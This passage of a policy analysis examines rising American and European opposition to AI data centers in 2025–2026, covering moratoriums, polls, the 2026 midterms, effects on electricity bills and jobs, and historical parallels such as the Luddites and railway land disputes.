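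### What this view predicts

Under the rival prediction, resistance may therefore rise before it falls. If it is correct, developers would win approvals by paying more while governments still need people, and those payments would stay at a few percent of a campus's cost. States that get a large share of their revenue from AI would become less willing to restrict it, even under politicians who campaigned against it. National governments would override local refusals more often as military uses of AI grow.

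If the theory of lost leverage is right, strikes and protests should later win less even when more people join them, and payments could shrink because nobody has to make them. Hostile polls at that stage would not be evidence against the theory, but a lasting halt to construction would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If voters stopped the buildout while the state still needed them, that assumption would be false, and they might keep their leverage.

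## How opposition to data centers grew in 2025 and 2026

American opposition to data centers began as scattered local disputes. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, every town council member who backed an Amazon data center lost re-election between 2023 and November 2024. Data Center Watch, a research project, included both cases in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Its later counts are probably the most widely quoted measure of the opposition.

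### How much opponents have blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch's totals peaked in early 2026:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | "dozens" | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
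| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The quarterly totals vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* gives $98 billion for a single quarter, well over half of the total for 2025, which its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts at $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another. The total reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, which Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* called a "structural shift rather than a cyclical spike", then fell by almost half in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of opposition groups jumped from 396 to 833 in three months, according to Fortune (2026), then grew by only ten. By then, every state except Hawaii had opposition groups.

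The dollar totals fluctuate because a few very large projects account for much of the value. In the first report, one project in Arizona and one in Virginia made up about 60% of the total. The number of projects is a steadier measure, and it more than doubled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even though the total value fell.

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The first report gave separate totals of $18 billion for blocked projects and $46 billion for delayed ones, but the summaries published since then have given only a combined figure.

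Even the "blocked" total can overstate how much investment was lost. The largest blocked project in the first report was a $14 billion campus near Phoenix that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts the second proposal as a separate project, so the first remains blocked. Without it, the blocked total falls from $18 billion to about $4 billion. Several delayed projects also won approval soon afterwards. Santa Clara, California, approved one after five months, and Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion campus by three votes to two.

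The values are also those developers announced, and a developer may announce a project without having the money, the power supply or a customer. The first report warned against attributing delays to opposition alone. It covered only 28 states, so some of the later growth probably comes from searching more places.

The count comes from 10a Labs, an AI security firm. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, noted that 10a Labs does research for AI companies and other technology firms, and that it compiled the first report using both language models and human analysts. 10a Labs sells detailed versions of its reports, which gives it some reason to present political risk as large, although that doesn't make its figures wrong.

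A separate count by Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, does not mix delays with cancellations. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae found community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. Data Center Watch's first total was also $64 billion, but it covered two years and was mostly delays.

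### Local moratoriums

Local governments adopted very few data center moratoriums before 2025. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 moratoriums from 30 states as of April 2026, although these include halts on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. Most last 6 to 12 months, and 50 had already expired or been replaced.

The number then rose much faster. Local governments passed 173 data center moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026), which used a later version of Bommarito's survey. Davis and Olson put the total at more than 300.

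Many of these halts respond to a particular proposal. In May 2026, the town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, New York, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium at a meeting where more than 350 residents turned out to oppose a planned 300-megawatt site. But Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, found that more governments were acting before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month halt after developers approached neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year halt after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, which also had no proposal, banned construction through 2031 because officials worried about the water supply. Officials in these places were learning from their neighbors, and people who expect resistance to grow think it will spread this way.

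The location of moratoriums matters more than their number, because a moratorium in a town where no developer wants to build has no effect on the industry. Some are in places where companies do want to build. Northern Virginia, Texas and Georgia have the highest concentrations of planned and unfinished sites, according to Davis and Olson. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that Georgia is also a leading state for local moratoriums. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to the trade publication DCD.

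Permanent bans are less common, but some have been very popular. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved one, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

### Statewide halts

State governments moved more slowly. Legislators had introduced 14 moratorium bills in 11 states by March 2026, and none had passed a chamber, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. By June, 14 states had considered a moratorium. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York, found that the bills differed greatly in scope. Virginia's would have covered any new data center above 1 megawatt, while those in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin set the threshold at 100 megawatts.

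Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have halted data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that was counting on the project.

New York became the first state to impose a halt on large data centers. In June, the legislature passed a one-year moratorium, cut from three years, on sites of 20 megawatts or more. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more for a year by executive order. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* argues that the direct effect on national construction may be modest because New York has not been one of the busier markets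 for large data centers. Davis and Olson report that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity.

Other states have mostly avoided copying New York. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) described governors and state lawmakers as hesitant, even though by then at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. But some states have slowed projects without calling it a moratorium. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new grid connections for data centers until the state's grid operator completed an audit, which is adding months to some projects. Pennsylvania passed a law requiring local government consent before the state issues permits. Because Texas is a much larger market than New York, Abbott's audit may delay more capacity than Hochul's moratorium.

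### What people tell pollsters

Poll results on data centers depend a lot on whether the question is about people's own area. Data Center Watch's first report cited a survey in which most Americans supported building data centers in general, but most were skeptical of one in their own community. Polls in 2026 that asked about people's own areas found clear majorities opposed: 59% of Americans in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, 67% of voters in the Fox News poll, and more than 70% of voters according to an Atlantic article quoted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026). These polls sampled different groups, so the differences between them aren't evidence of a trend.

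At first, opposition came from both parties. Of the politicians who publicly opposed large proposed projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats, according to Data Center Watch's first report. Large projects are mostly in Republican states, which partly explains why more of the opponents were Republicans. Republicans tended to complain about tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democrats about the environment.

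In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87% called them a factor of some kind, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. Democrats were much more likely to do so. But data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The two findings are compatible because a voter asked about one issue at a time can call ten of them major, but has to leave most of them out when asked to pick the top two or three. The ranking is probably the better guide to how people will vote.

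### The November 2026 elections

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. By Data Center Watch's count, 32 of the winners in the 34 governors' races that the Associated Press had called supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The 12 include the incoming governors of some states that are very important to developers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia had called for a pause on construction and that Gina Hinojosa of Texas had urged Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet.

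These results are weaker evidence about voters than they look. "Stronger regulation" can mean anything from a disclosure rule to a near-ban. The count also covers only winners. If the losers held similar views, voters had no real choice on the issue. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium at first but came to support one under pressure from a Republican opponent who took a harder line.

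The national swing to the Democrats could also explain the wins by Democrats who opposed data centers. The party won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. In a year like that, almost any position Democrats held would have looked like a winning one. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, called opposition to data centers critical to his victory, but winning candidates are not neutral judges of why they won. Data Center Watch had written in September that there was "limited evidence" that the issue consistently decides elections.

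The swing can't explain everything, though. Republicans must have won at least a few of the 34 governors' races, so support for tighter rules was not confined to Democrats. Voters also weighed in on data centers directly, passing 40 of 41 local measures to limit or ban them, according to The Week. In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments restricting large data centers in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

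Residents are most likely to organize a vote where they expect to win it, so 40 wins out of 41 local measures don't show how the country as a whole would vote. The Washington Post, quoted in The Week, also argued that voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centers, since many measures sought temporary moratoriums or financial guarantees from developers who wanted tax breaks. That seems right for those measures, but not for Monterey Park's permanent ban.

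Georgia's utility commission may matter more than any of the local votes because its rulings affect much of the state. Democrats won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when data centers' effect on utility bills was a prominent issue. In November 2026 they held those seats and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Across the country, super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give to candidates, spent millions supporting the industry, but Ruddock thinks this achieved little.

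Most of the winners do not take office until January 2027, so they have had little chance to act. Two days after the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that he was discussing what to propose. Its report gave the examples of disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers, but did not include a moratorium, which Crowley had endorsed during the campaign. The industry has also started to adjust. OpenAI published a set of commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expected that winners who had promised moratoriums would try to deliver them, and warned that their communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

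### Opposition in other countries

Some countries restricted data centers before ChatGPT made AI a major public issue. By early 2022, Ireland's grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin because the local network was short of capacity. The Dutch government temporarily halted permits for the largest sites that year. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court ordered officials to reconsider the permit for a Google data center in Santiago because of its possible effect on groundwater. Google then restarted the permit process with a design that used less water. These disputes arose over electricity and water rather than fear of losing jobs to AI.

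European opponents have since become more confrontational. In November 2026, several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data center in Amsterdam as part of a two-day protest across Europe, according to Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). Data Center Watch has begun tracking opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa, but still considers opposition in the United States to be ahead.

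### How the record fits each prediction

Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the early part of the argument that resistance will grow. Opposition to data centers spread from town to town, and politicians campaigned on it before the midterms, sooner than Leicht had expected.

The record is much weaker evidence that displaced workers will join neighbors in opposing data centers. Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents were mostly worried about utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. These complaints could keep growing as companies build more sites, even if AI replaced no workers. They could also fade if developers built quieter sites that used less water and paid for their own power. No state has yet adopted a lasting statewide moratorium. New York's lasts a year, and companies were building relatively little there. The 2027 legislative sessions in Georgia and Texas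 will be a better test, because a long halt in either state would affect a major market.

People who expect resistance to fade can accept nearly all of this record, since they think opposition may rise before developers learn what it takes to satisfy it. They would expect Tract's second project in Arizona and the measures calling for financial guarantees. The permanent bans and preemptive moratoriums are harder for them to explain. A town that blocks data centers before anyone has made an offer is not obviously bargaining, though a short moratorium can give it time to prepare for negotiations.

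It is not yet clear whether the fraction of planned capacity that opponents stop has changed. Relae's count of cancellations rose from 7 to 16 in a year when capital spending by the four largest companies rose 84%. If cancellations had kept pace with spending, there would have been about 13, and a difference of three projects could easily be chance. Construction has continued at a record pace. SemiAnalysis thinks the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Nearly half of that is already at an advanced stage of construction, so most of what the new governors could stop is capacity planned for 2028 and later.

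## Whether people blame AI for electricity bills and lost jobs

Both predictions are consistent with public anger during the buildout, but only one depends on that anger growing along with AI. The anger will grow this way only if AI's harms grow, people notice them, and people blame AI rather than something else. Higher electricity bills and lost jobs are the two harms with enough research to check these conditions.

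### How a data center changes a household's bill

A new data center affects the price of electricity itself, the price of keeping power plants in reserve, and the cost of the grid.

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand rises. The last plant they need sets the wholesale price for all of them, so one large new user can raise the price of all the electricity sold in that hour. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), models the American market hour by hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers. It estimates that data centers raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average nationwide. The effect was more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia, but very small in Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers. The researchers think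 the effect in Texas was small because the state built more new supply than anywhere else in the country.

Some grid operators also pay power plant owners to commit to being available in the future. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., buys these commitments in capacity auctions, normally three years ahead. It forecasts demand to decide how much to buy, and it pays all winning bidders the same price. A forecast of new data centers therefore raises what customers pay for existing plants, and can do so before the data centers open. The price per megawatt per day was $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the next, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has been above $320 in all three auctions since then.

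The third effect can lower bills. Power lines and transformers cost about the same however much electricity flows through them, so utilities spread that fixed cost over everything they sell. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A data center that draws about 285 megawatts around the clock would buy another 2.5 billion:

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales (kilowatt-hours) | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
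|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | 10 billion | 10 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | $1 billion | 12.5 billion | 8 cents |
| It needs new equipment costing $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 12.5 billion | 11.2 cents |
| The utility buys the equipment, but the data center closes | $1.4 billion | 10 billion | 14 cents |

In this example, where everyone pays the same rate, other customers gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $250 million a year. Regulators can instead make the data center pay for its own equipment, which would remove the increase for other customers.

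Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four large American grids and estimated the infrastructure cost of data center growth at $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centers paid 38% of it and residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share.

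### How much of the increase data centers caused

The largest estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. It attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%, to data centers, Utility Dive reported. Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. About $6.2 billion of the previous auction's cost came from data centers that hadn't been built yet, according to an earlier Utility Dive report.

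These sums are smaller for a household than they sound. Divided among 67 million people, $6.3 billion is about $94 a person per year, and businesses, including data centers, will pay a good part of it. According to Power Magazine, PJM also points out that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own their plants or have separate contracts.

Studies of the bills people actually pay find much smaller effects, and sometimes the opposite effect. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered the average American household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers look harmless in any such study. Watten and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the length of the interstate highways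 that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. They assume that the highway plan affects where data centers go but has no other connection to recent electricity prices, once they account for each state's population and economic output. That is hard to verify, since states with many miles of highway may also have more open land for cheap wind and solar power, for example.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that rates tended to be lower where demand grew, though developers' preference for cheap power could explain part of this correlation. They attributed much of the increase in rates to extreme weather and to utilities replacing old poles and wires, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?* The laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the data through 2025.

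Two other teams found small increases. Researchers at MIT used data from 2010 to 2024 and estimated that data centers raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The effect was larger at investor-owned utilities and absent at cooperatives. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, compared prices at 42 utilities serving 385 data centers with an estimate of what prices would have been without new ones. They found that data centers caused about 4% of the increase in household prices and 15% of the increase in industrial prices from 2020 to 2025, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the increase due to data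 centers comes to $1.70. The team found a clear increase only from data centers that rent space to other businesses, not from those belonging to the largest technology companies.

Much of the disagreement comes from the periods the studies cover. The first very high PJM capacity price took effect in June 2025, so a study that ends in 2024 misses all of the increase the market monitor measures. Household rates roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media. The studies also measure different things. The market monitor counts a single charge in one region. Kay and colleagues hold the supply of power plants fixed, which raises their estimate of what extra demand costs. Watten and colleagues get a lower estimate because they let supply respond and average over whole states.

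Funding may also influence the findings. Utilities provide much of the funding for EPRI, the nonprofit research group where Watten and Blanford work. Google supported a Columbia University review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, that put more weight on poor planning and regulation than on demand. Still, Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result, and New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not. Yet."

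That seems about right for the country as a whole. Data centers probably explain little of the national increase up to 2024, but they probably explain a large part of one fast-rising charge in the PJM region since then. The harm is also likely to grow. Kay and colleagues project that by 2028 data centers could raise wholesale prices by 20% if construction is moderate, and by 50% if developers build everything they have announced and run it constantly. EconoTimes later reported a lower central estimate of 12.3% from the Dallas Fed.

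### Whom people blame for their bills

Many Americans blame data centers for higher energy bills, but more blame utility companies. In March 2026, three-quarters of American adults told Pew Research Center that their home energy costs had gone up in recent years. Of these, 64% called utility companies' desire for profit a major reason, 43% said the same of data centers, and 26% weren't sure about data centers (*Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills*, 2026). Consumer Reports had also found in November 2025 that utility profits were the most commonly cited reason.

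Fewer people blame data centers when pollsters make them choose among causes. The Center Square, a news service, found in March 2026 that 15% of registered voters blamed AI data centers for rising electricity costs. Another 22% thought companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits, which is a complaint about utilities at least as much as about AI. In July, people surveyed by America Is All In (2026), a campaign group that promotes clean energy, put most of the blame for higher utility bills and gas prices on the cost of oil and gas and the war with Iran. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether people have come to blame data centers more as the buildout has grown.

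Electricity bills may not be the main reason people oppose data centers. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a Harvard poll in which people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community. Latitude Media called data centers a "convenient scapegoat" for anger about bills. If that is right, the anger could continue even where data centers pay their full costs. It could also fade for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cheaper natural gas.

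### What AI has done to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence on jobs comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow one set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help do or take over.

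They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group of young workers is therefore 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

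Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and the losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

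Evidence from other countries is mixed. A review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites similar findings on the hiring of young people in the United Kingdom. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). In a separate Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A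 weak job market for all young people could explain the Canadian pattern without AI.

The American gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and that makes it hard to turn into a political grievance. Someone who is laid off knows which employer did it and has former colleagues in the same position, but an applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether the reason was AI, high interest rates or a better candidate. People may therefore blame AI too little for jobs that employers never advertised. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) found that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies that have other causes, so people may also blame AI too much for layoffs.

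Fear of job loss is already much more common than job loss. In the Reuters poll in June, more than half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, and 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk, according to DG Trésor. The American fear hardly varied with age or education, even though the measured losses are among young workers, so most of the fear must come from news, conversation and guesses about the future rather than experience. But Gallup found that the expectation of job losses rose about twice as much among adults under 30 as among all adults, which hints that experience is starting to matter.

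These polls measure what people expect, so they don't show whether someone who loses a job will blame AI for it or vote differently as a result.

### How workers displaced by robots voted

Industrial robots are the best-studied recent case of machines replacing workers. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used traits such as age and education to estimate which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, because robots might already have pushed the most affected workers into other work. They then measured each person's vulnerability by combining this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly each country was adopting robots. The most vulnerable people were more likely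 to vote for radical-right parties.

In *Political machinery: did robots swing the 2016 US presidential election?*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found a similar pattern in the United States. Donald Trump did better in areas where industry had adopted more robots, even after they accounted for competition from imports. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if robot use had not increased in the years just before the election. This calculation is fragile because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost any factor that helped him could have decided them.

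So automation did change votes, but the politicians who gained campaigned against immigration and, in Trump's case, trade deals, rather than against robots. Many voters seem to have accepted that immigration and trade were to blame. *Misattributed blame?* (Wu 2022) used a 2016 national survey and found that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favor limits on immigration.

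Experiments suggest that this redirection is hard to undo. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) told Americans about layoffs caused by new technology, outsourcing or bad management. Respondents generally wanted the government to do more, mostly through trade protection rather than payments to the workers, although trade barriers can't bring back jobs lost to machines. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) gave American workers information about automation in three experiments. The workers came to see automation as a threat to American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade didn't change.

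A Spanish survey suggests otherwise. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked workers about compensation and also about slowing technological change, an option Di Tella and Rodrik had not offered. Most workers thought new technology was good for their workplace. The minority who feared displacement were not noticeably more likely to want compensation, but they did want the government to slow the technology down. Displaced workers may have seemed uninterested in restricting machines partly because researchers and politicians rarely asked them about it.

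### Office workers and a product with a name

Redirection could be less likely with AI than it was with industrial robots. Few voters in 2016 could have named a company that made factory robots, whereas an office worker who loses work to ChatGPT knows the product and who sells it. Data centers also give people something to oppose close to home. Candidates already campaign against them, so a voter who wants to punish AI companies has someone to vote for. Many people already blame data centers for their electricity bills, even though most studies found that they had added little to the average household's bill.

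University graduates have also been less drawn to anti-immigration parties than factory workers have, so these parties may gain less from office automation than they did from robots. But office workers can blame foreign competitors too. A programmer who can't find work may blame companies that move jobs to India or hire on temporary visas, and some companies do both. Many office workers also depend on AI in their jobs, and frequent users have so far viewed data centers more favorably than other people have.

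The link from harm to anti-AI politics is therefore fairly strong for electricity, although anger doesn't closely follow actual costs and polls don't show whether it is growing. The link is still weak for jobs, because measured losses are small and mostly invisible to the people who suffer them. Experience with robots suggests that larger job losses would change elections. Whether they would also slow the buildout would depend a lot on whether politicians told displaced workers to blame AI or something else.

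## Past technologies that public opposition stopped, and those it did not

Public anger alone has rarely decided whether a technology went ahead. English textile workers failed to stop the machines they smashed in 1811, but San Franciscans who objected to freeways in 1959 got their way. People already use this history to attack opponents in debates about AI. The Nation reports that critics called Senator Sanders a Luddite for proposing a national ban on new data centers.

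### The Luddites and the threshing machines

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who wrecked machinery between 1811 and 1817. Binfield argues in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) that they did not oppose machines in general. In Nottinghamshire they broke wide knitting frames, which employers used to make cheap, shoddy stockings with workers who hadn't served the legal apprenticeship. Around Manchester they attacked steam looms, and in Yorkshire they attacked shearing frames, which replaced men who trimmed woolen cloth by hand. War had closed export markets and food was expensive, so a wage cut could mean hunger.

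The British government sent about 14,000 soldiers against the frame breakers. On March 20, 1812, Parliament passed *The Frame Breaking Act*, which made it a capital crime to destroy a knitting or lace frame and was due to expire two years later. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records an objection in the Commons that the law would be useless because police, rewards and troops had already failed. In the Lords, according to Hansard, Earl Grosvenor wanted to reform abuses instead.

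Binfield thinks spies and soldiers helped end the Luddite attacks, as did the return of foreign trade, cheaper food, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. The Luddites therefore gained a little, but they didn't stop employers from using the machines.

Farm laborers had more success in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830, when they attacked 514 threshing machines in six months. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found riots in 26% of English and Welsh parishes known to have the machines and in 14% of the others. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and the amount of heavy clay in a parish helps predict how much wheat it grew. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer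 riots. Parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work, also had fewer riots.

The army put down these riots too, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published abstract omits this finding, which is a reason for some caution about it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr also concluded that the riots had slowed the spread of the machines. Local resistance can apparently cause long delays even after the state has crushed it.

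### Why governments backed machines or blocked them

For most of history, rulers sided with workers against new technology. In Aviva Investors' *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, calls this a "technology trap", in which craft guilds had political influence and the support of monarchs, and growth stayed slow. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, Frey gives the example of King Sigismund of Poland, who in 1523 forbade craftsmen to invent anything new. Rulers feared that unemployed workers would riot and threaten the political order. Officials in Shanghai were still refusing to support a steam cotton mill in 1876 because the guilds opposed it.

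In *The Technology Trap*, Frey argues that British governments were the first to side with innovators, partly because guilds had lost influence as markets became more integrated. A review of the book in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* adds that Britain also wanted greater dominance of the world economy. Britain kept industrializing even though ordinary workers gained little at first. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 46%, while wages for poorer workers stagnated or fell.

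Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, agrees that Britain's advantage was a government that consistently backed innovation, since British workers resisted machines as workers did elsewhere. A 1551 law had banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woolen cloth, and the authorities enforced the ban for more than two centuries. Parliament repealed the law in 1809, two years before the Luddite attacks began. Well-organized workers in the West Country kept machines out for longer, and the woolen industry there declined.

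According to Mokyr, whether resistance works also depends on how much the losers have at stake compared with the gains to everyone else, and on how easily the losers can organize. Organizing is easiest for people who live close together, know each other and have campaigned before. British handloom weavers had as much to lose as anyone, but they were scattered and failed to slow the power loom.

Opponents turn to politics because a market gives them no way to vote "no", as Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, points out. Someone who dislikes a product can refuse to buy it but can't stop others from buying it. Mokyr describes how a society decides whether to adopt a technology with a simple formula:

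G = αG<sub>M</sub> + βG<sub>D</sub> + (1 − α − β)G<sub>V</sub>

G<sub>M</sub> is the market's decision, G<sub>D</sub> is the decision of a designated body such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and G<sub>V</sub> is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of cases that the market and designated bodies settle, respectively. Much of the fighting over technology is about these weights, because each side wants the decision made by whichever of the three it expects to decide in its favor.

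Governments can also stop countering resistance to technology. Mokyr (1992) argues that after 1850 British resistance moved from riots into trade unions and schools, that the government did nothing to counter it, and that this contributed to Britain's loss of technological leadership. Mokyr admits the size of this effect is hard to measure. But if the argument is right, resistance revived after machines had come to dominate the economy, in a form that soldiers couldn't suppress. In the Nobel lecture *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) named populism and technophobia among the present threats to progress.

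### Railways and shale gas

British landowners had far more power to stop railways than the Luddites had to stop looms. Private companies planned and paid for Britain's railways, and Mokyr (1997) calls the adoption of railways there largely a private decision. But a company needed an act of Parliament to force owners to sell land along its route, and Parliament was full of landowners. It rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825, then passed one in 1826 after the promoters moved the route away from the estates of some opponents. The House of Lords rejected the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832 and approved it the next year. By Victorian accounts, the company had meanwhile raised what it would pay for land from about £250,000 to about £750,000.

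Railway companies won over landowners as a group by paying them. Once Parliament had passed an act for a line, the company could force any remaining owners to sell, so no single owner could hold out for an unlimited price. The companies were much less generous to people without political power. Poor tenants in the cities often lost their homes to the tracks and got little or nothing. A data center developer usually has no power to force a sale, although the utility that builds its power line often does.

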